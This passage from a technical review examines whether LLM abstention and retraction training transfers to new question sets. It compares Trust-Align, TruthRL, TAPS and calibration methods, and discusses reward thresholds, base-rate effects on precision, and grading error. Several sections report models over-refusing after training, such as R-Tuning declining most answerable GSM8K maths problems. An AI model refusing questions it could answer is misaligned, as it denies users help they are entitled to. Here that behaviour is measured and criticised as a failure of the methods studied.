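| Gemma 4 31B, without thinking | 83.3% | 95.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.7% | 92.1% |

Trust-Align 3B's place on the frontier is only weak evidence in its favor. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained correctly almost as often while attempting 35 points more of the answerable questions. Trust-Align 3B attempted 43.6% of them and every other configuration attempted at least 78.7%, so it had no close competitor at its attempt rate. The frontier also compares different models, most of them much larger, and doesn't show what the 3B model could have achieved with another kind of training.

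Some of the model's ability to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones carried over from Trust-Align training to *Minecraft*, but so did a strong tendency to refuse, which made the model much less useful. To raise its refusal rate on unanswerable questions from 35.7% to 89.3% by refusing at random, the model would have had to turn 83% of its other responses into refusals. It would then have attempted at most 17% of the answerable questions, but it attempted 43.6%.

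### What released models can show

Abstain-R1 and Trust-Align have published training methods, but for most commercial models, outsiders don't know which questions the developer used to train abstention. They therefore can't tell which test questions are out of distribution. A model that abstains well on law and badly on medicine may have had more abstention training on law, or no abstention training on either subject.

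Jackson and colleagues found that different models scored highest on their index in different subjects. This might mean that abstention varies with the subject, but it could also reflect differences in knowledge. A model that knows less medicine than law can score lower in medicine even if it is equally good at recognizing what it doesn't know in both. Comparing subjects would require separate abstention rates for the questions a model could and couldn't answer.

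Liang and colleagues cite AbstentionBench's finding that mainstream models often fail to abstain across a wide range of questions. According to Thakur and colleagues, models in AbstentionBench also abstained less after fine-tuning for reasoning. This suggests that training for something other than abstention can weaken it, but it isn't evidence about whether abstention learned on one set of questions carries over to another.

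Thakur and colleagues varied the conditions but kept the model and the missing facts the same, which shows more clearly what abstention depends on. Each *Minecraft* question begins with a short scenario, such as a player riding a horse across the plains. When they removed the scenario for ten models, the average rate of correct abstention rose from 51% to 57%, and the models attempted about as many answerable questions as before. This may be partly because scenarios steer the search towards familiar but unhelpful pages.

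Turning on thinking mode had a larger effect when the models had no documents. Correct abstention fell by an average of 14 points across 13 models. In over half of the cases where a model no longer abstained correctly, its answer was that the item or feature didn't exist. Each model's parameters were the same in both modes, so its stored knowledge can't explain the difference.

### When the task changes too

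Several of these tests change the task as well as the subject of the questions. Abstain-R1 was trained on maths problems with missing conditions and tested on facts about a game. Trust-Align models learned to use only the supplied documents, but in *DECLINECRAFT* a model may also answer from memory. The search failed to find the source passage for 9% of the answerable questions, and by Trust-Align's standard the model should usually decline those. They account for only a small part of the 56% it declined.

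The difference between reading and remembering matters most for closed-book questions. When Thakur and colleagues ran the same *Minecraft* questions without documents, the average rate of correct abstention across the 40 configurations was 17%, compared with 56% when the models had five passages. Gemma 4 31B abstained correctly on 6% of the unanswerable questions without documents and 83% with them, and it attempted about 95% of the answerable questions both times.

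The passages help because the model can check the question against them. If a page lists leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour, the model can see that copper is missing, but a model working from memory has no such list. Good abstention with documents is therefore a poor predictor of abstention without them. This supports the view that abstention depends on the kind of task, but it also weakens the case against transfer between closed-book question sets, because most of the failures described here come from tests that supply a text or a list of options.

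## The case for training confidence and setting the abstention threshold separately

To decide whether to abstain, a model needs an estimate of how likely its answer is to be right and a threshold below which it declines to answer. The best threshold depends on the use. A pub quiz player loses little from a wrong guess, but someone checking a drug dose would want the model to decline unless it was nearly certain.

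Fine-tuning a model to say "I don't know" sets its confidence estimate and its abstention threshold together, because the labels contain a threshold. Cheng and colleagues labeled a question "I don't know" unless the model answered it correctly ten times out of ten, so the model learned to decline unless it was almost certain. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), who rebuilt R-Tuning for comparison in *TruthRL*, used that label only for questions the model got wrong in all 256 tries, which trained it to answer even when it was very unlikely to be right.

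The third view is that developers should train the confidence estimate and choose the threshold afterwards. Suppose a model trained on Wikidata questions retracts few of its wrong answers about celebrities' families. It may still assign lower confidence to its wrong answers than to its right ones, with the threshold set too low. Raising the threshold would then fix the problem without retraining.

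### How a reward sets a threshold

Suppose a model earns 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and *r* for abstaining. If its answer has a probability *p* of being right, then on average

- answering earns *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1
- abstaining earns *r*

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 and abstaining earns *r*, a model with probability *p* of being correct should answer when 2*p* − 1 > *r*, or *p* > (1 + *r*)/2. Abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 give thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. If *r* is −1, abstaining is as bad as being wrong, so the model should always answer. If a wrong answer loses *c* points instead of 1, the threshold is (*r* + *c*)/(1 + *c*). The same rule works for retraction if *r* is the reward for a retracted answer.

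For example, a model that is 60% likely to be right about a celebrity's daughter should answer if abstaining scores 0, because answering scores 0.2 on average. It should decline if abstaining scores 0.5.

TruthRL, the reinforcement-learning method of Wei and colleagues, uses these rewards and compares each response's score with the average for several responses to the same question. The standard reward for abstaining is 0, but they also tried −0.5 and 0.5 in one side experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, which had retrieved documents to read. The model declined 15% of questions with a reward of −0.5, 24% with 0 and 34% with 0.5, so the abstention rate rose with the reward, as the rule predicts.

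### Why the threshold depends on calibration

The rule uses the true probability of being right, but a model has only an estimate of it. The estimate is calibrated on a set of questions if it matches how often the answers are right, so 75% of the answers given with 75% confidence should be correct. An estimate can be calibrated on one set of questions and not on another.

Here is an invented example in which a model answers three groups of new questions:

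| Confidence | Actually right | Average reward for answering |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 0.4 |
| 80% | 60% | 0.2 |
| 60% | 20% | −0.6 |

With a reward of 0 for abstaining, the threshold is 50%, so the model answers all three groups. It should have declined the last group, because answering it loses 0.6 points per question. The threshold fails to transfer because the model is overconfident on these questions. If it were underconfident, it would decline questions worth answering.

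To work with a single threshold, the confidence estimate only has to separate answers that are right often enough to be worth giving from those that aren't. But if developers want to choose any threshold and have it mean the same thing on new questions, the estimate has to be calibrated across its whole range.

In the example, the model still ranks the groups correctly, so raising the threshold to 70% solves the problem. If all three groups were right 30% of the time, no threshold would help. Moving the threshold can therefore fix poor calibration but not poor ranking.

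### TruthRL on new question sets

Wei and colleagues trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on Natural Questions, which mostly needs one fact per question, and on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, which need several. The results below are closed-book and use the standard reward of 0. "Before" means the original model with only a prompt, and the last column is calculated from the other figures.

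| Model | Test set | Right, before → after | Wrong, before → after | Share of answers right, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | CRAG | 30.6% → 24.9% | 48.1% → 8.7% | 74% |
| | Natural Questions | 27.7% → 23.5% | 60.1% → 25.0% | 48% |
| | HotpotQA | 24.6% → 22.5% | 60.7% → 12.7% | 64% |
| | MuSiQue | 7.9% → 3.6% | 76.7% → 5.3% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CRAG | 40.1% → 38.7% | 44.5% → 16.3% | 70% |
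| | Natural Questions | 43.9% → 43.8% | 49.2% → 30.9% | 59% |
| | HotpotQA | 34.0% → 33.2% | 53.9% → 18.9% | 64% |
| | MuSiQue | 10.5% → 8.2% | 64.7% → 16.0% | 34% |

Much of the trained abstention carried over to MuSiQue. Llama gave about a quarter as many wrong answers as before training and kept most of its correct ones. If it had refused more questions at random, it would have answered about 3.4% of questions correctly instead of 8.2%.

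The threshold carried over less well. With a reward of 0 for declining, the model should answer only when it is more likely right than wrong, so more than half of its answers should be correct. That was true on CRAG but not in three of the six tests on other sets. On MuSiQue, both models would have earned more by declining every question.

Training with supervised "I don't know" labels gave much worse results when the subject changed more. After training on CRAG, Wei and colleagues' version of R-Tuning declined 91% of the grade-school maths problems in GSM8K and solved only 2%, whereas the original model had solved 83%. The TruthRL model declined 3% and solved 85%, so abstention training doesn't necessarily make a model refuse questions it could answer.

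### Training for accuracy and selecting afterwards

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, took the decision to abstain out of the model altogether. Their method, TAPS ("Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select"), has three steps:

1. Reinforcement learning trains the model only to answer correctly, with 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for anything else.
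2. A separate estimator scores the model's confidence in each answer.
3. The system withholds any answer whose score is below a threshold, which the developer can change at any time.

They tried four confidence estimators. The simplest uses the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer. The second asks the model whether its answer is true. The third, semantic entropy, samples ten more answers and measures how much their meanings vary. The fourth is a linear probe, which they refitted after the accuracy training.

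The comparison measures risk, the share of given answers that are wrong, at matched coverage, so that neither method can gain an advantage just by refusing more questions. If an abstention-trained model answers half the questions, TAPS answers the half with the highest confidence scores.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B closed-book. PopQA has short questions about subjects of varying fame. The figures below are averages over the three models, calculated from their results. In these figures, TAPS uses the probe.

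| Abstention training | Test set | Coverage | Risk, abstention training | Risk, TAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | Natural Questions | 45.7% | 43.4% | 30.3% |
| | PopQA | 21.7% | 29.0% | 25.8% |
| | TriviaQA | 60.9% | 14.5% | 6.4% |
| TruthRL, *r* = −0.5 | Natural Questions | 58.7% | 37.5% | 35.4% |
| | PopQA | 26.0% | 29.9% | 27.3% |
| | TriviaQA | 81.6% | 14.6% | 14.9% |
| TruthRL, *r* = 0 | Natural Questions | 59.5% | 37.1% | 35.7% |
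| | PopQA | 27.7% | 29.5% | 28.2% |
| | TriviaQA | 80.3% | 14.2% | 14.2% |
| TruthRL, *r* = 0.5 | Natural Questions | 56.3% | 36.3% | 34.2% |
| | PopQA | 29.2% | 34.1% | 29.3% |
| | TriviaQA | 80.6% | 13.8% | 14.3% |

TAPS had lower risk than R-Tuning, by 8.1 points on average. Its advantage over TruthRL was only 1.5 points, and it won 17 of 27 comparisons. TAPS had 5 points less risk than TruthRL on Qwen3-8B but slightly more on the other two models, so the two methods are roughly equal.

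The coverage column is stronger evidence against abstention training. Raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.75 should make a model answer fewer questions, but coverage hardly changed, and on PopQA it rose slightly. In another test, with Qwen2.5-7B, coverage stayed near 100% when the reward for abstaining was −1. It fell sharply at −0.9, where the threshold is only 0.05, and raising the reward further had little effect.

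The reward evidently failed to set the threshold, even on questions from the training source. With a threshold of 0.75, fewer than 25% of the answers should be wrong, but all three models were wrong more often than that on Natural Questions and PopQA. Moving the threshold would also change nothing if the models were almost certain about every question, either that they knew the answer or that they didn't, but that wouldn't explain so many wrong answers. Wei and colleagues' side experiment had the expected result, but it used retrieved documents and covered one model.

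### What abstention training improves

At a fixed coverage, a model can lower its risk by answering better or by choosing better which answers to withhold. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions wrong, then learns to withhold 50 answers, 42 of them wrong. Of the 50 answers it still gives, 18 are wrong, so the risk is 36%. If training also corrects four of those, 14 remain and the risk falls to 28%.

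Zhang, Wang and colleagues used this kind of accounting to compare TruthRL, with a reward of 0 for abstaining, to the original models combined with a separate confidence estimator. The original models would have got 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined wrong. Of the answers withheld using semantic entropy, 84.6% were wrong, compared with 59.5% of those withheld using simple answer probabilities. TruthRL was therefore no better than a good estimator at choosing what to withhold. Its advantage came from answering more questions correctly, which ordinary accuracy training also achieves.

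This suggests that some apparent gains from abstention training are gains in knowledge or in recalling it. It also explains why the accuracy step matters so much to TAPS. At the coverage TruthRL reached with a reward of 0, the original models with a probe had an average risk of 31.5%. Accuracy training lowered this to 26.0%, compared with 26.9% for TruthRL.

None of these tests trains on one dataset and evaluates on another. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a separate model on each dataset's training questions and fitted the probe to the same source. TAPS therefore shows that a developer can move the threshold freely, but it doesn't show that a given threshold, or even the ranking behind it, remains reliable on questions from another dataset. Semantic entropy needs no labelled answers, so it might be easier to use on other datasets, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues didn't test that either.

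Developers can also add an estimator to a model that already abstains, but the estimator can only make the model abstain more, not less. Zhang, Wang and colleagues fitted a probe to the answers of a TruthRL-trained Qwen3-8B. The combination sometimes beat TAPS at low coverage, but it couldn't raise coverage above TruthRL's own level, because the model had given no answer to restore when it said "I don't know".

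### Early tests of confidence on new questions

If confidence transferred well, setting the threshold separately would solve most of the problem. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to predict P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer, from the question alone (*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*). Classifiers trained only on TriviaQA were also informative on other tasks, but they were often poorly calibrated there. They were mostly underconfident, so a model that kept the same threshold would abstain too often.

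Training on a wider range of tasks improved the predictions throughout. It reduced the calibration error but didn't remove it, because the underconfidence turned into overconfidence.

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* that fine-tuning on a thousand answers marked right or wrong was enough to beat the standard ways of estimating confidence, and that the estimates generalised well. They also found that prompting alone was not enough to produce good confidence estimates.

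They also found that many models could estimate the uncertainty of other models. This is useful in practice, but it suggests that an estimator can learn which questions are hard in general, as well as what a particular model knows. R-Tuning's labels had the same ambiguity.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write an answer, discuss its doubts and state a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 − (1 − *q*)² for a correct answer and −*q*² for a wrong one. The squared terms are a penalty known as the Brier score.

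If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average reward is

*p* × [1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (1 − *p*) × *q*²

The average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, *q*, equals its real chance of being right, *p*. It then equals *p*², which rises with *p*, so the model also does best by giving its most likely answer. The reward contains no threshold for abstaining.

With a logarithmic penalty instead, a model facing a hard question can get a higher reward by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence. Damani and colleagues saw this in an artificial prediction task, where accuracy fell to zero, but not when they trained on HotpotQA.

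The main experiment trained a Qwen2.5-7B model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions with supporting paragraphs, after removing one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. It then tested the model on six other question sets. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped into ten confidence bands. The ranking score, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance.

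| Test set | Answers right | Calibration error | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (training source) | 62% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| TriviaQA | 61% | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| SimpleQA | 12% | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91% | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| GPQA (science) | 42% | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| MATH-500 | 45% | 0.19 | 0.72 |
| GSM8K | 86% | 0.20 | 0.74 |

The model trained to give its confidence had an average calibration error of 0.21 on the six new sets. A model trained only for correct answers had an error of 0.46, and its ranking score was 0.50, no better than chance. Damani and colleagues also trained a model with a fixed reward for abstaining, which had a calibration error of 0.35 and a ranking score of 0.59. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because they had to tell this model never to abstain and then ask it for a confidence estimate, which it hadn't learned to give.

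TriviaQA and SimpleQA are the closest to Yang and Jia's Wikidata questions, since both are closed-book and factual. Calibration carried over to TriviaQA but not to SimpleQA. One reason may be that the model got about 61% of TriviaQA right, almost the same as on HotpotQA, so it would look well calibrated there even if it stated similar confidence everywhere. Across the table, calibration error tends to grow as accuracy moves away from 62%. But the model did more than repeat one number, because its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better on TriviaQA than on its training source.

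The errors also go in opposite directions. With only 12% of SimpleQA answers right, a calibration error of 0.34 must be mostly overconfidence. On CommonsenseQA, where 91% were right, the error must be mostly underconfidence. A single threshold would let through too many answers on SimpleQA and withhold too many on CommonsenseQA.

A separate classifier can also be poorly calibrated on new datasets. Damani and colleagues trained one on HotpotQA answers, and its calibration error was 0.06 on SimpleQA but 0.37 on TriviaQA. They acknowledge that their own method also often has high calibration error on new domains, and that the model may be very confident in several contradictory answers to the same question.

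### Resetting the threshold with a small sample

Defenders of abstention training can therefore object that confidence has the same transfer problem as abstention, but a bad threshold is easy to fix. A developer can collect a few hundred of the model's answers to the new questions, mark them right or wrong, and choose the threshold that gives an acceptable error rate. To have the model answer a chosen share of the questions, the developer needs only the confidence scores.

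Suppose a developer grades 300 answers about celebrities' families. The model's confidence is above a possible threshold on 100 of them, and 75 of those are correct. The true accuracy above that threshold is then probably between about 66% and 84%. This estimate is precise enough to correct a badly placed threshold but not to guarantee a particular error rate.

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, provide related evidence from an older kind of system that picks its answer from a supplied passage. They trained the system on SQuAD, then trained a small classifier, called a calibrator, to predict whether each answer was right. The calibrator used only the lengths of the passage and the answer, and the system's five highest answer probabilities.

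The test questions were half from SQuAD and half from a dataset that neither the system nor the calibrator had seen. Some calibrators trained on SQuAD alone, while others also had 1,600 examples from a third dataset. Kamath and colleagues measured how many questions each version could answer while staying 80% accurate, averaged over 20 combinations of datasets:

| Method | Coverage at 80% accuracy |
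|---|---|
| System's own probabilities | 48.2% |
| Same, after also training the system on the third dataset | 51.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and the third dataset | 56.1% |
| Perfect selection | 74.9% |

The extra examples helped more when used to train the calibrator than when used to train the system itself, even though they came from a different source than the test questions. This supports training the calibrator separately. But it did only 2.4 points better than a calibrator trained on the same amount of data from SQuAD alone, and all the methods were far from perfect selection.

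The experiment doesn't directly test the reply about small samples. Kamath and colleagues gave the calibrator no labelled examples from the new test source, and coverage at 80% accuracy measures how good the ranking is, assuming somebody has already found the right threshold.

Developers can also adjust a model's weights by retraining it on a small sample, but when Yang and colleagues did this for MMLU, the model began to decline many questions it could answer. Retraining can change the abstention rate, but it is hard to reach a particular rate this way, whereas a developer can try every possible threshold on the same 300 answers.

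Resetting the threshold can't repair a poor ranking, such as the 0.55 that Damani and colleagues found on GPQA. It also requires the developer to know which kind of question is coming. If users mix easy questions on which the model is underconfident with hard ones on which it is overconfident, some wrong answers will score higher than some right ones, and no single threshold can separate them. The system would need either a different threshold for each kind of question and a way to tell the kinds apart, or a confidence estimate that works across all of them.

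## Whether a lower score means that transfer failed

Precision depends partly on the base rate of wrong answers, which differs widely between question sets. A model's precision can therefore drop on a new set even if the model distinguishes right answers from wrong ones as well as before, or stay high even if it no longer distinguishes them.

### One model at three base rates

Yang and Jia fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to retract wrong answers to Wikidata questions. On new questions from the same source, recall was 84.5% and precision was 78.2%. They don't report the false-retraction rate, but their figures imply that it was about 24%. The test set has 1,202 answers, and the reported rates fit an even split of 601 wrong and 601 correct. That split would mean the model retracted 508 of the wrong answers and 142 of the 601 correct ones.

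Suppose the model keeps both rates on other question sets. If a share *w* of the answers is wrong, then

precision = 0.845*w* / (0.845*w* + 0.236(1 − *w*))

| Answers | Wrong ones retracted | Correct ones retracted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 601 wrong, 601 correct | 508 | 142 | 78% |
| 100 wrong, 900 correct | 85 | 213 | 28% |
| 1,000 wrong, 142 correct | 845 | 34 | 96% |

The first row describes a real test, and the other two are calculated. The model behaves the same way in all three, but a developer who saw precision fall from 78% to 28% might conclude that the training hadn't transferred, and one who saw it rise to 96% might conclude that it had transferred perfectly.

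A precision of 28% would still be a problem for users, since most retractions would be of correct answers. The developer could reduce the problem by making the model retract less readily.

Recall and the false-retraction rate don't have this weakness, because recall is calculated only from the wrong answers and the false-retraction rate only from the correct ones. They can still change if the new set produces a different kind of wrong answer, such as near misses.

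### Comparing with random retraction

If a model retracted answers at random, its precision would equal the share of its answers that were wrong. On a set where 88% of answers are wrong, a precision of 88% is therefore no better than chance.

This matters for Celebrity, Yang and Jia's set of questions about celebrities' families. The test set for Qwen2.5-7B has 1,000 wrong answers and only 142 correct ones, and the one for Olmo2-7B has 1,000 wrong answers and only 209 correct ones. The figures below are for the original models, steered towards treating every answer as false. The last column can be calculated from the others.

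| Model | Precision | Precision at random | Wrong answers retracted | Correct answers retracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.5% | 87.6% | 70% | 84% |
| Olmo2-7B | 82.2% | 82.7% | 74% | 77% |

Both models did slightly worse than random retraction. Olmo's gap is small enough to be chance, but Qwen's isn't. Yang and Jia added correct answers from the dataset when the models produced too few, and Qwen may have done worse because it treated those answers as less plausible than its own mistakes. They used steering to show what makes a model retract, so poor discrimination isn't surprising.

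The Qwen result would look like a success only without the baseline. The same model, fine-tuned and tested on Wikidata questions, had 83.5% precision and 79% recall, close to the steered model's 85.5% and 70%. But the fine-tuned model retracted only about 16% of correct answers, compared with 84% for the steered model.

High precision can also rest on very few retractions. The untrained, unsteered Qwen had 97% precision on Celebrity, but it retracted only 30 answers, 29 of them wrong. Retracting 30 answers at random would do at least that well about one time in ten.

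### Why the two F1 scores move apart

For abstention before an answer, An and colleagues use two F1 scores, each equal to 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*). A known question is again one that the original model answered correctly, and the precision *P* and recall *R* are:

- Answering recall = known questions still answered correctly ÷ all known questions
- Answering precision = known questions still answered correctly ÷ all questions answered
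- Abstention recall = unknown questions declined ÷ all unknown questions
- Abstention precision = unknown questions declined ÷ all questions declined

A 2026 rerun of R-Tuning trained models on TriviaQA to reply "I don't know" to questions whose answers they didn't know. The table compares the results with the scores a model would get by declining every question or by giving all its original answers. Both baselines are calculated from the original models' accuracy.

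| Model and test set | Known questions | Abstention F1 | If it always declined | Answering F1 | If it always answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, TriviaQA | 65.6% | 71.6 | 51.2 | 77.3 | 79.2 |
| Llama3-8B, SciQ | 72.5% | 58.2 | 43.1 | 69.9 | 84.1 |
| Llama3-8B, Natural Questions | 40.9% | 78.1 | 74.3 | 47.0 | 58.0 |
| Llama3-8B, SimpleQA | 6.8% | 96.1 | 96.5 | 14.6 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 54.7% | 74.3 | 62.4 | 75.8 | 70.7 |
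| Qwen3-8B, SimpleQA | 5.6% | 63.6 | 97.1 | 12.6 | 10.6 |

With R-Tuning, Llama's abstention F1 rises from 71.6 on TriviaQA to 96.1 on SimpleQA, while its answering F1 falls from 77.3 to 14.6. Neither change alone is reliable evidence of how well the training transferred. A model that declined every SimpleQA question would get an abstention F1 above 96.1, and one that answered every question would get an answering F1 of only 12.7.

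SimpleQA's harder questions change the base rate, and that alone explains most of the rise in Llama's abstention score and roughly half to three quarters of the fall in its answering score. If Llama had declined the same shares of known and unknown questions on SimpleQA as on TriviaQA, its abstention F1 would have been about 95 and its answering F1 about 48, assuming that fine-tuning never turned a right answer into a wrong one. If fine-tuning did so for one known question in twenty, the scores would be about 87 and 31.

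The rest comes from the model's behaviour. The scores imply that Llama declined 34% of known questions on TriviaQA and 91% on SimpleQA under the first assumption, or 22% and 85% under the second. Some of the known SimpleQA questions were probably lucky guesses that a good model should decline, but it is hard to believe that most were.

Qwen3-8B and Llama have similar answering scores on SimpleQA, 12.6 and 14.6, but they behave quite differently. Llama became too cautious on the hard questions, while Qwen kept guessing at them. Qwen declined only about 48% of the unknown questions, down from about 79% on TriviaQA.

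Abstention F1 scores from different papers may not measure the same thing. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a benchmark on Arctic science, counts an abstention as correct only when none of the answer options is valid, whatever the model knows. So a model loses precision when it declines a question it can't answer if one of the options was right.

### A moved threshold or lost discrimination

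A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve separates the two ways behaviour can change. For retraction, it plots recall against the false-retraction rate at every threshold. Random retraction gives a diagonal line, and a model that discriminates well has a curve far above it. The base rate affects neither axis, so a set with more wrong answers of the same kind would give the same curve.

If only the threshold has moved, the model is at a different point on the same curve, and both rates have risen or both have fallen. If recall has fallen and the false-retraction rate has risen, the new point is below the old curve, so the model distinguishes known from unknown questions less well. Qwen3-8B fits this second pattern, since on SimpleQA it declined fewer of the unknown questions than on TriviaQA and, on either assumption above, more of the known ones. Both rates rose for Llama, so its threshold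 moved towards caution, though it may also have become worse at distinguishing the two kinds of question.

Yang and Jia's steering experiments show how far a model can move without retraining. These are results for Llama-3.1-8B on Wikidata, with the false-retraction rates calculated as before:

| Model | Correct answers retracted | Wrong answers retracted |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.8% | 25.8% |
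| Fine-tuned, steered towards believing its answers | 2.7% | 28.5% |
| Fine-tuned | 23.6% | 84.5% |
| Fine-tuned, steered towards disbelieving them | 99.5% | 100% |

Steering cut the fine-tuned model's recall from 85% to 28%, although its parameters and the questions stayed the same. Judging by recall alone, one could mistake this drop for the loss of most of the training. The steered model's recall was also almost the same as the untrained model's, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the gain from fine-tuning came from better discrimination and how much from a greater readiness to retract. However, steering may also disturb the information the model uses, rather than only changing its threshold for retracting.

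A model trained to abstain gives only one point per dataset, and a developer needs a score for each answer to draw a curve. The fine-tuned Llama ends every response with "is the correct answer" or "is not the correct answer", so the probability it assigns to "not" could serve as that score.

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) measured changes in both ranking and threshold. They measured ranking by AUROC, the area under the ROC curve. They trained a separate scorer on Qwen3-14B's answers to 2,000 TriviaQA questions and used 500 more questions to convert its scores into probabilities that an answer was right. As in TAPS, the system withholds answers that score below a threshold. They then used the same scorer and conversion on Natural Questions.

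| | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, trained scorer | 0.852 | 0.787 |
| AUROC, original model's own confidence | 0.779 | 0.648 |
| Share of given answers right, threshold 65% | 83.8% | 54.3% |
| Share of given answers right, threshold 85% | 88.7% | 66.2% |

The trained scorer's ranking was somewhat worse on Natural Questions, but still better than the original model's confidence was on TriviaQA. The threshold transferred badly. At a threshold of 65%, more than 65% of the answers given should have been right, but only 54% were. Under the scoring rule Terven and colleagues used, the system did worse on Natural Questions than if it had declined every question.

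Setting a stricter threshold of 85% raised the share of answers that were correct to 66%, just above the original 65% requirement, but reduced the share of questions the system answered from 14.7% to 4.3%.

Results across more datasets also depend on the pair chosen. *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026), a study of methods for detecting wrong answers, picked the threshold that gave the largest gap between recall and the false-alarm rate on one dataset, then applied it to three others. It did this 96 times in all, across several models and grading methods. The best method had a balanced accuracy of 69%. Balanced accuracy is the average of two percentages, the share of right answers classified correctly and the share of wrong answers classified correctly, so random guessing scores 50% whatever the base rate. The averages for individual pairs of datasets ranged from 62% to 75%.

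### What a comparison across datasets should report

To show whether retraction transferred, a report needs at least the following for each question set:

- Recall and the false-retraction rate, with the counts behind them. Readers can then work out the precision at any base rate.
- The base rate of wrong answers before any retraction.
- The result of retracting the same number of answers at random.
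- Confidence intervals. Qwen's false-retraction rate on Celebrity rests on 142 correct answers, so it is uncertain by about 6 points either way. If the method involves training, the intervals should also cover differences between training runs. When Terven and colleagues compared versions of their reinforcement learning, the better version changed from one random seed to another.
- A check of whatever decides which answers are right and which responses count as retractions, done separately on each set.

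An AUROC is worth adding where the model provides a score, but a high value can come from cues in the wording. *PARALLAX* (2026), a study of hallucination detectors, compares each detector with one that uses only the text. If the two do about equally well, the first may not be using any information from inside the model.

Grading errors matter most when nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. Suppose a language model grades the answers and misgrades 5% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. If 655 of 1,000 answers are right, under 3% of those it marks as right are really wrong. If only 70 are right, it marks about 67 of them as right, along with about 47 wrong ones, so about 41% of the questions labelled as known are really unknown. A model that correctly abstained on those unknown questions would appear to abstain too often.

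An and colleagues compared their judging model with a second one. The two agreed closely on SimpleQA, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and less on SciQ, at 0.83, partly because some SciQ questions have several valid answers and the dataset lists only one. Two judging models can make the same mistakes, so a comparison with people is more informative. Yang and Jia's judging model, which decides whether a response is a retraction, agreed with human labels on 39 of 40 Wikidata examples and 38 of 40 Celebrity examples. With so few examples, its true agreement on Celebrity could be anywhere from about 83% to 99%.

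*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends having people grade a sample of the answers too, using it to estimate how often the judging model accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones, and correcting the final score with those rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that using the same correction for several models needs to be justified. The same caution seems sensible when using one correction for several datasets, given how much agreement varied in An and colleagues' tests.

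Grading may account for part of the poor result on Natural Questions. Terven and colleagues graded by exact match with a list of accepted answers, then reviewed 150 responses from the two datasets by hand, with help from ChatGPT. Of the 62 that exact matching marked wrong, 40 were right. They chose the sample to cover different kinds of cases, so this isn't the grading error rate for the whole test. Correcting only the reviewed responses reduced the system's average loss on Natural Questions from 0.012 points per question to 0.004, a loss too small to distinguish from zero with 500 questions.

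## Whether models carry one error signal across question sets

Treating abstention as a general skill assumes that a model's activations mark wrong answers in much the same way whether the question is about a politician's birthplace or somebody's daughter. If each kind of question has its own error signal, there is less reason to expect abstention trained on one kind to carry over to another.

To look for a shared error signal, researchers try to read it with a probe. They also try to change it by steering and see what the model does.

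### Probes and steering vectors

At each layer, a model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, usually several thousand, called its hidden state, *h*. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, which gives a single score, θ·*h*. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, use two such probes. Logistic regression turns the score into a probability:

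probability that the answer is correct = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ·*h*))

Training searches for the weights that best fit a set of answers already marked right or wrong. The mass-mean probe needs no search, because its weights are the difference between two averages:

θ = average *h* for correct answers − average *h* for wrong answers

Both probes classify an answer as correct if θ·*h* is at least zero.

Steering can use the same difference of averages, *v*, but adds it to the hidden state:

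new *h* = *h* + α*v*

A positive α pushes the model towards treating the answer as correct, and a negative α pushes it towards treating the answer as wrong.

Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers, and the average was (2, 1) for correct answers and (−1, 2) for wrong ones. The difference is (3, −1). A new answer at (1, 1) scores 3 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 2, so the mass-mean probe classifies it as correct. Steering with α = −0.5 moves it to (−0.5, 1.5), where it scores −3 and the probe classifies it as wrong.

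A probe can show that information is present, but the model may never use it. If steering along a direction changes what the model does, that is better evidence that the direction matters to its behaviour.

### A probe that predicts retraction better than truth

Yang and Jia trained their belief probes on 2,400 answers, 800 each from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SciQ. Half were wrong answers written by GPT-4-turbo. The training data included no questions from Wikidata or Celebrity, and the labels contained nothing about retraction.

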